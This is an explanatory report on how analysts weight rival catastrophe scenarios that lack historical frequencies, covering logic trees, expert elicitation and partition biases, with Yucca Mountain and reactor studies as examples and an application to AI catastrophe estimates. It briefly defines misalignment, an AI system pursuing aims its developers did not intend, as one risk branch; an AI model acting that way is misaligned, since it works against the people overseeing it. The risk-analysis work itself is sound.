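# Weighting rival catastrophe scenarios that have no recorded frequencies: expert judgment, logic trees and their use for advanced AI

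## Why some catastrophes have no frequency to count, and the tools used instead

Weighting rival scenarios is a way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, or has happened too rarely to calculate a rate from past events. Experts usually disagree about how such an event would come about, so analysts write down several accounts, give each a weight between 0 and 1 for how credible they find it, work out what each implies, and combine the results. Nuclear engineers, seismologists and volcanologists developed the method from the 1970s to the 1990s, mostly for reactors and waste stores that had to satisfy a regulator. People estimating the risks of advanced AI face much the same difficulty, with less evidence.

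A scenario here is a described causal path from present conditions to a defined catastrophic outcome. Definitions of that outcome vary. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 66 sources and found that some estimate the chance of human extinction, others the chance of a global catastrophe or the collapse of civilisation, while others leave the severity open. For AI, the thresholds range from more than a million deaths to the death of everyone. In this report, "AI catastrophe" means any outcome in that range that advanced AI systems cause, through misuse or their own behaviour. Extinction would also kill more than a million people, so the probability of passing the low threshold is at least as high as the probability of extinction. Forecasters who give different figures may be using different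 thresholds.

### When counting fails

The usual way to estimate a frequency is to divide the number of past events by the number of years on record. This works if there are enough events to count and whatever produced them still operates in the same way.

An empty record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Beard and colleagues give the example of asteroids of a size that has a true probability of 0.004 a year of striking the Earth. A century of observation would contain no strike about two times in three, and an analyst who divided zero by a hundred would then report no risk at all. Some events could not appear in the record because they would leave nobody alive to record them. When there are only a handful of events, the estimate can change sharply if researchers find another or decide that two were the same event. If the underlying process is changing, even a long record may describe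 conditions that no longer hold. For example, an estimate of the danger of an escaped virus may be too high if it is based on past laboratory accidents, since safety standards have risen, but too low if it is based on past pandemics, since people now travel more and live closer together.

Yucca Mountain in southern Nevada, where the US Department of Energy proposed to bury high-level radioactive waste, has all these problems to some degree. The fear was that a dike, a sheet of molten rock rising through the crust, would cut through the tunnels. *Volcanic Hazard Assessment at the Proposed Yucca Mountain High-Level Radioactive Waste Repository* counts six small volcanoes that erupted within 20 kilometres of the mountain during the Quaternary, roughly the past 2 million years. A review for the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Evaluating Igneous Activity at Yucca Mountain*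 (2008), found no evidence that molten rock had crossed the repository's footprint in 13 million years. It also reports general but not total agreement that the volcanism is waning, which makes it hard to say how far back the relevant record goes. One expert, whose model appears in *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), allowed for four possibilities: a steady rate of eruption, a rising rate, a low background rate between bursts, and the start of a new volcanic cycle.

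Still, the changing rate is a limited problem in Nevada. Volcanic rates there shift over millions of years, so the current rate, whatever it is, will barely change over the 10,000 years the first forecast covered. The NRC reviewers also judged any probability above 1 in 10 million a year inconsistent with the few nearby eruptions in the past 5 million years. The estimates they accepted lie between that figure and 1 in a billion.

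Advanced AI has no comparable ceiling. No AI catastrophe has occurred, and the process that could cause one is changing quickly as developers replace their systems with more capable ones. Ten years is a long forecast for AI, even though ten thousand is a short one for a volcanic field. One could count smaller AI failures and extrapolate from them, and Beard and colleagues mention an attempt by Yampolskiy, which did not produce a probability. They also point out that assessing a danger of this sort can alter it, since people who take a threat seriously may do more to prevent it, though this does not apply to volcanic eruptions.

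### Two kinds of uncertainty and two meanings of probability

A geologist who cannot say whether an eruption will hit the store is unsure in two ways. Even someone who knew the correct eruption rate could not name the year of the next eruption. This is *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance variation in the process itself. The geologist also does not know the correct rate, or the correct model of why eruptions happen where they do. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, separate the two with a thought experiment. If an analyst had thousands of years of earthquake records from a site, the epistemic uncertainty would fall almost to nothing, but the strongest shaking in the coming year would be as much a matter of chance as before.

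Smaller amounts of data do not always have that effect. After a 1999 survey suggested there were more buried volcanoes around Yucca Mountain, the Department of Energy's project drilled, dated the rock and consulted experts again. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation of the probability of volcanic intersection* (2008) reports that the experts' new range of probabilities was broader than the 1996 range, partly because they now took more models seriously.

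Budnitz and colleagues concede that the border between the two kinds of uncertainty is somewhat arbitrary, and one of their own cases illustrates this. Analysts studying the Peach Bottom reactor in Pennsylvania wanted to know what internal pressure would burst the containment building, and experts spread their probabilities over five candidate pressures. The experts had read the question in different ways and argued about it at length. Some took one of the five to be the true bursting pressure, with nobody knowing which, while others thought the same building might fail at different pressures on different occasions. The group eventually decided that the chance variation was generally small, dropped it, and treated the uncertainty as ignorance of a single number.

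"Probability" has two senses. As a frequency, it is the share of repeated trials in which something happens. As a degree of belief, it is a person's confidence in a claim, including claims that are simply true or false, such as "this model of the volcano is right". *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, by Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, uses coins to show the difference (PSHA is probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which calculates how likely various strengths of earthquake shaking are at a place). Tim owns two biased coins, which land heads with probability 0.3 and 0.4. Tom owns three, with probabilities 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If someone picks one of the boys at random, then one of his coins at random, the chance of heads is about 0.54. If the whole draw is repeated before every toss, 0.54 is also the long-run frequency of heads. But if the draw happens once, out of sight, and the same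 boy keeps tossing the same coin, the long-run frequency is 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8, and 0.54 describes only what a person who missed the draw should expect. Rival models of a volcano, or of how AI development will go, are like the coin drawn once.

Probability estimates for AI catastrophe are mostly degrees of belief. Of the sources Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on someone's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument, and this group included every source on AI.

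### Fault trees, event trees and logic trees

Risk analysts draw three kinds of tree diagram that look alike. The proposed waste store can illustrate each, with invented numbers for the fault tree and the event tree.

A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to what must go wrong for it to occur. If the failure at the top is "waste enters the groundwater", a canister must be open and water must reach it, so these two conditions meet at an AND gate. "A canister is open" has an OR gate beneath it, since either corrosion or molten rock would be enough to open one. If corrosion has a probability of 0.02, molten rock 0.0002, and water reaching an open canister 0.5, and these are independent, the failure at the top has a probability of about 0.0202 × 0.5, or 0.01. Independence is a large assumption, and fault trees work badly when one cause can disable several parts at once.

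An event tree runs the other way, from a triggering event to what follows. Suppose molten rock enters the tunnels. With probability 0.7, say, it stays underground, and the damaged canisters leak slowly into the groundwater. With probability 0.3, it breaks through to the surface and throws out ash mixed with waste. That branch then forks on wind direction, with a probability of 0.2 that the wind blows towards inhabited land. Contaminated ash therefore reaches people in 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, of the cases in which molten rock enters the tunnels.

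Analysts can agree on the steps that lead to a catastrophe and still reach very different estimates of its probability. Beard and colleagues describe two analyses of the risk that influenza research might start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Each fork of a logic tree, by contrast, holds rival answers to a question that has a single right answer, and the weights on its branches add up to 1. *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (1996) illustrates this with an estimate of how often eruptions hit the nuclear waste store. The estimate is the number of past eruptions divided by the number of years and by the area of the region, then multiplied by the area of the store. The period, the region and the eruption count are all uncertain,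 so each gets a fork. In the example, the past 3.2 million years gets a weight of 0.8 and the past 10 million gets 0.2. A larger region gets 0.6 and a smaller one 0.4. Counting a big volcanic centre as one eruption gets 0.5, as does counting it as several. The three forks make eight routes through the tree, and the route through the shorter period, the larger region and one of the two counts has a weight of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24. Depending on the route, the same rocks give a frequency of between 1.5 and 6.9 hits per billion years.

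That was a teaching example. The real panel had ten experts, and each expert's tree had thousands of branches. The panel's mean estimate was roughly one chance in 60 million a year, according to Coppersmith, Jenni and colleagues in *Update to the Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis, Yucca Mountain, Nevada*.

### Combining the branches

The rule for combining rival models is the law of total probability. Write E for the catastrophe and H for a model of how the world works. Then

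P(E) = sum of P(E given H) × P(H), taken over all the models.

P(E given H) is the probability of the catastrophe if that model is right, and P(H) is the model's weight. Suppose that two models are in play. Model A, with a weight of 0.7, gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.001 per decade. Model B, with a weight of 0.3, gives it 0.1. The mean estimate is

0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0007 + 0.03 = 0.0307 per decade.

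In the example, the risk is 0.1% if model A is right and 10% if model B is right. Someone who cannot tell which is right should expect 3.07%, although neither model gives a risk near that figure. Nearly all of this mean comes from model B. Setting model A's figure to zero would only lower the mean to 3%, whereas reducing model B's weight from 0.3 to 0.1 would lower it to about 1.1%. For this reason, Budnitz and colleagues warn against giving a decision-maker only the average when epistemic uncertainty is large.

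The law holds only if the models form a partition, meaning that they do not overlap and together cover every possibility. The second condition presumes comprehensive knowledge, which nobody can take for granted, as *Logic-trees*, part of the manual for the earthquake-hazard program OpenQuake, acknowledges. Seismologists also dispute whether a weight is a probability at all.

### Where the trees came from

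Fault trees and event trees came into reactor regulation through a study of an accident that had never happened. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major accident at a nuclear power plant. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen planned to calculate the probabilities of a great many chains of component failures and add them up. The work took three years and $3 million, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) in 1975, with an appendix on event trees. Data on many of the failures were thin, but the executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the uncertainty justified, according to the NRC's own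 later account. Critics attacked the calculations.

Seismologists had rival models of the ground itself, and in 1984 Kulkarni, Youngs and Coppersmith proposed the logic tree as a way to carry those models through a hazard calculation. Within a few years, two large studies used formal expert judgment to estimate earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the eastern United States. One was from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the other from the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body. At most sites their mean estimates differed significantly, while their medians, the values with half the weight on either side, were much closer. Models A and B show how this can happen: the median there is 0.001, and model B's estimate could be much higher without changing it. Several years of comparison did not fully explain the differences, and in 1993 the NRC, the Department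 of Energy and the Institute set up the committee that wrote the 1997 guidelines. Budnitz and colleagues declined to rule on which study had been right. They concluded that such differences came more from procedure than from earth science, and they devoted much of their guidance to the handling of experts.

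## Drawing up the list of rival scenarios

For an event nobody has seen, it is hard to list scenarios that cover every possibility without overlapping, and a gap or an overlap can change the estimate a great deal.

In the earlier example, models A and B put the risk at 0.1% and 10% per decade, and the weighted mean was 3.07%. Suppose the analysts overlooked a third model, C, which deserves a weight of 0.1 and gives a 50% chance. With the weights of A and B scaled down to make room for it, the mean becomes 0.9 × 3.07% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 7.8%. Leaving C off the list gives it a weight of zero, which here omits more than half the risk. An omission can also make the estimate too high. If C gave no chance of catastrophe, the correct mean would be about 2.8%. Multiplying a chain of conditional steps, a common way of estimating AI risk, has the same problem because each chain covers only one route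 to catastrophe.

Overlap between scenarios causes different errors depending on how the analyst uses the list. If the analyst adds up the probabilities of several events, any case that fits two of them is counted twice. Suppose "terrorists use AI to make a pathogen" has a probability of 4%, "an AI system's biological skills lead to mass deaths" has 5%, and cases that fit both descriptions make up 3%. The chance of at least one is 4 + 5 − 3, or 6%, rather than 9%. If the analyst instead assigns weights that must sum to 1, the total still looks right, but a duplicated scenario gets two shares of the weight. Suppose branch A gives a probability of 0.1% and branch B gives 10%. Weighting them equally gives a mean of 5.05%. If B is listed as two nearly identical branches and all three branches are weighted equally, the mean rises to 6.7% without any new evidence.

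A careful list of rival models of a volcano has no overlap, because only one model can be right. But two routes to an AI catastrophe could both happen in the same decade, so a list of routes is a partition only if the analyst adds a rule for such cases.

### How the list affects the weights

Even a proper partition can be drawn in many ways, and people's probabilities depend on which partition they see. In the classic demonstration, *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), participants saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would account for. Some saw the full diagram, which had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Others saw a pruned diagram with three of the named branches missing. Anyone who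 noticed the missing branches should have moved their whole share into "all other problems".

They moved only a small part of it. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures for college students and for professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience.

| Who saw the pruned diagram | Branches removed | "Other" in the full diagram | "Other" if the missing shares had moved there | "Other" as judged |
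|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches still on the page. Among the students in the first row, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a pruned diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. The groups of mechanics were small, but their results give no reason to hope that expertise solves the problem, even though mechanics know that ignition systems fail.

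People also blamed a set of faults for about 30% more of the failures when the researchers presented it as two branches instead of one. If splitting model B had the same effect, its weight would rise from 0.3 to 0.39 and the mean risk from 3.07% to about 4%. The number of top-level branches and what they covered affected people's judgments, but adding more detail beneath a branch made little difference.

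Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three possible explanations: people may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which causes belong under which heading, or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important.

A more general account came from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, and the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

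P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)].

Suppose "death in an accident" has a support of 3 and "death from any other cause" has 7. The judged probability of an accident is then 30%. If the accidents are spelled out as traffic accidents, drowning, electrocution and any others, the event is the same, but more instances come to mind. If this raises the support to 4, the judged probability rises to 4/11, or 36%. Spelling out the other causes instead would lower it. The theory's experiments confirmed both effects. They also found that the judged probabilities of the parts tend to add up to more than that of the whole, and that this happens less when people judge frequencies. Asking for frequencies may not be enough to remove the bias, which was still large in the car study even though it asked for failures out of 100. Someone weighting models of AI development also has no frequency to judge.

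People also tend to divide probability equally among the possibilities they have in mind. Someone who knows nothing about ten candidates will probably give each a 10% chance of winning. But the number of possibilities people have in mind depends on the wording of the question. In experiments that Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich published in 2003, some participants judged how likely Sunday was to be hotter than every other day of the week, while others judged how likely the hottest day was to be Sunday. These are the same event, but the first wording suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven. Across questions of this sort, 49% of people who saw the second kind of wording gave exactly the equal-share answer, against 19% of those who saw the first. The wording still mattered when participants had some information to go on. Those who had read part of a job candidate's recommendation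 letter gave the candidate a median chance of 40% under one wording and 23% under the other.

Those groups had only 20 to 75 people each. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the five studies with 603 Americans. They found a weaker effect in most of the probability judgments, including the one about the job candidate. The effect did not appear consistently in one of the original weather-style questions or in a task where people chose between a safer option and a bet. The effect is therefore real, but probably smaller than the 2003 studies found.

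Fox and Robert Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), applied the idea to the kind of list that risk analysts use. They argued that people start with equal probabilities for all the branches and then adjust too little. Participants who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed some. Starting from equal probabilities also helps to explain the car results. "All other problems" was one of seven branches in the full diagram and one of four in the pruned one, so its starting share rose only from 14% to 25%, whereas its proper share grew sixfold in the first pruned diagram.

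An analyst can try to subtract the bias if it has a regular form. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* starts from a model in which a stated probability is a weighted average of a person's support for the event and an equal share for each event on the list. Suppose someone gives support 70% of the weight and the equal share 30%, and their support for a scenario is 5%. On a list of ten scenarios they would say 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 10%, or 6.5%. On a list of two they would say 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50%, or 18.5%. An analyst who has both answers can solve for the weights and the 5% support. This correction depends on the model being right, which it may not be, since support may itself change with the wording. Even without a correction, asking about the same scenario on two lists takes little effort and shows how large the bias is.

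### Which models get a branch

Every extra branch attracts weight, so someone has to decide which models get a branch. The most developed procedure is in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), which builds on the 1997 earthquake guidelines written by the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). A study has to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". Participants first evaluate the available data, models and methods, partly through a workshop where proponents of alternative models can argue for them. A team builds the logic tree only after this evaluation. A model can therefore be fully considered and still not get a branch, and under the standard of defensibility, a model that nobody can defend should get no weight, not even a small one.

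Giving a model that the analysts do not believe a weight of even 1%, to avoid an argument, can greatly change the result. Suppose they give a weight of 0.99 to model A, which puts the risk at 0.1%, and the remaining 0.01 to a model they do not believe, which puts it at 50%. The mean is then 0.099% + 0.5%, or about 0.6%. This is six times model A's estimate, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the model they do not believe. Token weights also make the tree bigger, and the 2018 guideline has a section on avoiding excessively large trees.

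The case for keeping minority views is that specialists have been confidently wrong. Slovic and colleagues mention doctors who treated enlarged tonsils with radiation, and the pesticide DDT, which came into wide use before scientists had considered its side effects. If the 1996 panel at Yucca Mountain had dropped every model it found unconvincing, it might have lost some that the experts took more seriously in the second round.

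These considerations conflict less than they seem to, because a model can be unpopular without being indefensible. A model that one geologist in ten accepts, with a mechanism and data behind it, belongs on the tree with a low weight, but a model that contradicts the dated rocks of a volcanic field should be left out, even if it has a famous advocate. This test may be less useful for AI, because very little has happened so far that could rule out a model of how a much more capable system would behave. A strict panel could reject nearly every account as unsupported and a lenient one could admit nearly all of them, so the panel's strictness might determine the estimate. For AI it seems safer to exclude a model only if it is incoherent or conflicts with something already observed, to publish the reason for each exclusion, and to show what the estimate would have been with the excluded model included.

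### The residual scenario

Even a careful panel will miss some possibilities. The *residual scenario* is the branch that covers them, and the car experiments suggest that experts will give it too little weight. In practice, omissions tend to be mundane. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the designers provided five emergency cooling systems but did not keep the control cables apart, and a single fire damaged all five. Slovic and colleagues list this among several paths to disaster that experts overlooked or misjudged. Another was that the operators at Three Mile Island repeatedly misdiagnosed what was wrong with their reactor.

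Even when the list is complete, an analysis can fail because the theory, the model or the arithmetic is wrong. John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, argued in 1976 that reactor systems were so complicated that the probability of serious errors in a safety analysis was "so big as to render meaningless the tiny computed probability of accident". He was referring to figures between one in ten thousand and one in a billion per reactor per year.

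Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg put this argument in a general form in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the catastrophe and let S mean that the argument for its low probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given S) × P(S) + P(X given not S) × P(not S).

An analysis gives only P(X given S), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that probability is 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million, to the total risk. This is a hundred times the calculated risk, which makes up only about 1% of the total. Refining the calculation from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 billion would therefore barely change the total, but an independent check that made a flaw less likely could change it substantially.

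The risk if the argument is flawed is hard to estimate, because the flawed analysis can't be used to estimate it. Sometimes a historical failure rate can be used instead. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first filled. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of failure for a new dam at 1 in a million, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the engineer's argument is unsound. Using the historical rate for the unsound case gives an overall chance of failure of about 1 in 29,000. AI has no comparable record, so any number used for this risk will be somebody's general impression.

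The argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it. It raises the estimate when the stated risk is tiny, because nearly any error then means the true risk is higher. Suppose instead that an analysis puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 12%, that there is a one-in-three chance the analysis is unsound, and that a reasonable person would say 2% without it. The combined figure is about 8.7%. For someone who thinks the sensible starting point is 30%, it is 18%. With estimates of this size, doubts about the analysis shift the debate to which starting point is right.

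### Twenty-four overlapping AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 categories of risk. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' answers and reasons. This one had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The 24 categories came from an earlier project that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks.

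For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as before, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy, which is a much looser threshold than a million deaths alone. Experts rated only the subjects they said they knew, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

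With no new mitigations, the panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest were AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.5%), weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) and the centralisation of power (18.0%). With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%. Three were at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two at 11% (power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment). Misalignment, meaning AI systems acting against human goals or values, was at 9%, and competition between developers was at 7%. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

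The individual figures may be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that the participants were AI risk specialists with no tested record as forecasters, that some had put themselves forward, and that people may worry most about the subjects they work on. Even if all 24 figures were right, together they would not give the probability of a catastrophe.

Five risks at 10% or more and nineteen at 5% or more add up to at least 0.5 + 0.95, or 1.45. The probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot add up to more than 1, so if these figures belonged to a single set of beliefs, the risks could not be exclusive. But the figures are averages over different groups of people, and such averages could total more than 1 even if each person regarded the risks as exclusive. The descriptions overlap in any case. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly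 belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. They also warn that the panel never assessed the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

The chance of at least one catastrophe depends heavily on how much the 24 risks overlap. If they were independent and at their floors, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9⁵ × 0.95¹⁹, or about 22%, so the chance of at least one would be about 78%. If every catastrophe on the list were also an instance of the most likely one, the chance of at least one would equal the chance of that one, which is 10% at the floors or 12% on the reported averages. With less overlap than independence implies, it could approach 100%. The same 24 answers are consistent with all of these figures, so any combined figure would mostly reflect an assumption about overlap that no expert was asked about.

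Part of the problem is that the list mixes events, such as a cyberattack, with conditions that make other events more likely, such as competition between developers and the failure of governance. The scale of harm also has a gap, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The level below "catastrophic" stops at $10 billion in losses and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. A rough classification may be good enough for ranking risks, which was the purpose of the study, but its categories cannot serve as the branches of a logic tree.

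### Repairing an overlapping list

Repairing the list starts with defining the outcome. An analyst who wants one probability needs one threshold and one end date, for example more than a million deaths caused by AI before the end of 2035. Conditions such as competition and weak regulation then move from the list of scenarios to an earlier branching point in the logic tree, where they can raise or lower the probability of everything that follows.

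The remaining cases need a rule that puts each of them in exactly one category. A workable rule is to classify each catastrophe by its first sufficient cause, meaning the earliest cause that was enough, given conditions at the time, to carry the outcome past the threshold. For example, a company might rush out a model under pressure from rivals, a group might use it to design a pathogen that kills two million people, and false rumours might add to the toll. An analyst using the Delphi categories could count this four times. Under the rule it counts once, as deliberate misuse, because the release alone would have killed nobody and the deaths from the attack had passed the threshold before the rumours had a significant effect. If two separate catastrophes occur before the end date, only the first counts.

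In practice, a fixed series of questions is easier to apply than a definition:

1. Does any outcome caused by AI pass the threshold before the end date? If not, the case goes under "no catastrophe".
2. Was the first sufficient cause something people did in order to cause mass harm? If so, it is misuse.
3. If not, was it an AI system pursuing an aim that its developers and operators did not intend? If so, it is misalignment.
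4. If not, was it a system failing at a task it was supposed to perform? If so, it is malfunction.
5. Anything left over goes to the residual.

Every case leaves the series at exactly one question, so the five branches form a partition. They may not be the best five, however. A slow loss of human control through ordinary economic competition would fall into the residual, and an analyst who takes that possibility seriously should add a question for it. Some cases will also be hard to assign, such as one in which an attack kills 600,000 people and a failed AI-run hospital system kills another 500,000, with neither cause enough to reach the threshold alone. The analysts can assign such cases to whichever cause took the total past the threshold, provided they write down this rule before anyone gives a probability.

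A quick way to test the list is to invent about twenty catastrophes and have two people separately assign each one to a branch. Where they disagree, the branches overlap or the wording is unclear. The residual branch needs dividing if similar cases keep ending up in it.

None of this can correct answers that experts have already given to an overlapping list. For 24 risks, asking about the overlap between each pair would take 276 questions, and the answers still wouldn't cover cases in which three or more coincide. It is simpler to question the experts again, asking first for the chance of any catastrophe and then how that chance divides among the branches. Some experts should get a version with two branches merged or one split. If the merged branch gets much less weight than the two separate branches got together, the difference shows how much the list is affecting the weights, and the analyst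 can publish it with the estimate.

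## Questioning the experts

Once analysts have listed the scenarios, they need people to judge how credible each one is and what it implies. *Expert elicitation* is a structured way to obtain such judgments as probabilities or ranges. It is slow and expensive, so regulators reserve it for questions that measurement cannot settle. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Use of Expert Elicitation in Predicting the Probability of Volcanic Events* (2007), the NRC wants an applicant to consider elicitation if any one of four conditions holds: the data are not reasonably obtainable, the uncertainties could affect whether the site complies, several models fit the data, or someone must judge whether a supposedly cautious assumption is cautious. The NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) treats it as a misuse of experts to have them guess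 a value that the project had the time and money to measure.

### From the question to the record

Analysts first define the quantity precisely enough that someone who knew everything that had happened could answer the question without asking what it meant. A question about an AI catastrophe must specify a threshold number of deaths, an end date and how to count deaths to which an AI system only contributed. The 1996 Yucca Mountain panel estimated the annual frequency with which a dike would cross the footprint of the waste store, so its experts did not have to guess how much waste would then escape. Two people with the same view of the technology may also give different probabilities because of unstated assumptions, such as whether governments will step in. Analysts can state the assumption in the question or ask the question once under each assumption.

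The next step is to choose the panel. For the Yucca Mountain project, leading figures in the field helped draw up a pool of candidates, from which the project chose ten experts. The US Department of Energy wanted people with published work, experience of the region or of similar geology, and enough free time. Members also had to defend their views under their own names and set aside their employers' positions. Five came from universities, two from the US Geological Survey, and one each from a national laboratory, a research institute and a private consultancy.

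The experts then need the same evidence, or their disagreements may only reflect differences in what they have read. The volcano panel had a shared collection of data, two field trips and a workshop on rival models. Its members also trained in expressing uncertainty as probabilities and did a trial elicitation before the real one.

Many facilitators ask for a range before a best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. An expert estimating how many buried volcanoes a drilling survey will find, for example, gives the lowest plausible number, then the highest, then a best guess, and last their confidence that the truth lies inside the range. The answers might be 2, 12, 5 and 60%. To compare experts, the analyst can stretch every range to the same confidence, say 80%. Here that means multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which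 moves the lower end to 5 − 3 × 1.33, or 1, and the upper end to 5 + 7 × 1.33, or about 14. This stretching is only a convention. Asking for confidence in the range makes little sense for a one-off event such as an AI catastrophe, since nothing that happens later could show whether the range contained the "true" probability.

The experts then see what their answers imply. One may discover that their preferred eruption rate would have produced ten volcanoes in a period from which only two are known. At Yucca Mountain, the analysts calculated preliminary results, the panel reviewed them together at another workshop, and each member could revise their judgments until the end. The final record includes the experts' reasons as well as their numbers, including their reasons for leaving models out, so that a later reader can tell which judgments a new discovery undermines.

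### The earthquake procedure

The SSHAC procedure was developed in response to the two American earthquake studies of the 1980s whose results differed widely. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the studies' faults included diffuse responsibility, too little face-to-face discussion, rigid rules for combining answers and too little feedback. The procedure addressed these faults by separating jobs that one expert had often done at once.

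- A *resource expert* presents data, including their flaws, without arguing for what they imply about the hazard.
- A *proponent* argues for a particular model and defends it against challenge, but has no say in its weight.
- An *evaluator* questions both, decides which models belong on the logic tree and with what weights, and takes responsibility for the result.
- A *peer reviewer* follows the study from its plan to its final report and checks that the evaluators considered all the relevant work and justified their choices. The reviewer does not have to agree with the weights.

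People can switch roles if they announce it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that evaluators who switched roles to present their own models have sometimes pointed out the models' weaknesses themselves, and a few have recommended against using the models.

A study can follow the procedure at any of four levels. All four have the same aim and need continuing peer review, but the amount of work differs greatly.

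| Level | Who builds the logic tree | Contact with outside experts | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A team of about two | Little or none; the team relies on the literature | About two |
| 2 | A small team | Individual calls, meetings or emails | Two or more |
| 3 | One or more teams of at least five, each agreeing on a single tree | At least three workshops | Four to seven |
| 4 | Five to ten experts, or four to six small teams, each with its own tree; a facilitator combines them | At least three workshops | Four to seven |

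Cost rises most between Level 2 and Level 3. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) places equal confidence in Levels 3 and 4, and Level 3 has become the usual choice for nuclear sites because, unlike Level 4, it doesn't require separate meetings with every expert. A Level 3 study of earthquake sources across the central and eastern United States still took more than three years, from September 2008 to December 2011, with about 15 evaluators and eight reviewers. The NRC also describes a narrower Level 3 study, on ground shaking, that took a year.

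The workshops at the higher levels usually last three to five days and have 25 to 50 participants. At the first, the evaluators identify the uncertainties that matter most to the result, and resource experts explain what data exist. At the second, proponents of rival models defend them in front of each other and the evaluators. The evaluators then build a preliminary tree and calculate which of its branches affect the answer. At the third workshop, they must defend that tree to the peer reviewers, who until then have mostly watched. Most of the model-building happens in smaller working meetings between workshops. The study ends when the reviewers sign a letter confirming that the evaluators followed the procedure and justified their judgments.

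Every study has to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations." The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its outer limits. For an eruption rate, the center might be 2 per million years, with most of the weight between 1 and 4 and limits at 0.3 and 9. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concedes that no quantitative test can prove that a study has represented all three. Confidence has to come from how the study was conducted and from the reviewers' approval, but in a small field the reviewers and evaluators probably know each other and may share blind spots.

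### Evaluating models and reporting a personal view

In a traditional elicitation, the interviewer tries to draw out what each expert knows without distorting it, and usually questions the experts separately so that they don't influence one another. An evaluator must instead judge how far the evidence supports each model after hearing that model's best advocate. Suppose a geologist is 90% sure that eruptions come in clusters. If the analyst wants the geologist's personal view, the clustering model gets a weight of 0.9. As an evaluator, the same geologist might give 0.6 to clustering, 0.3 to a steady rate and 0.1 to a declining one.

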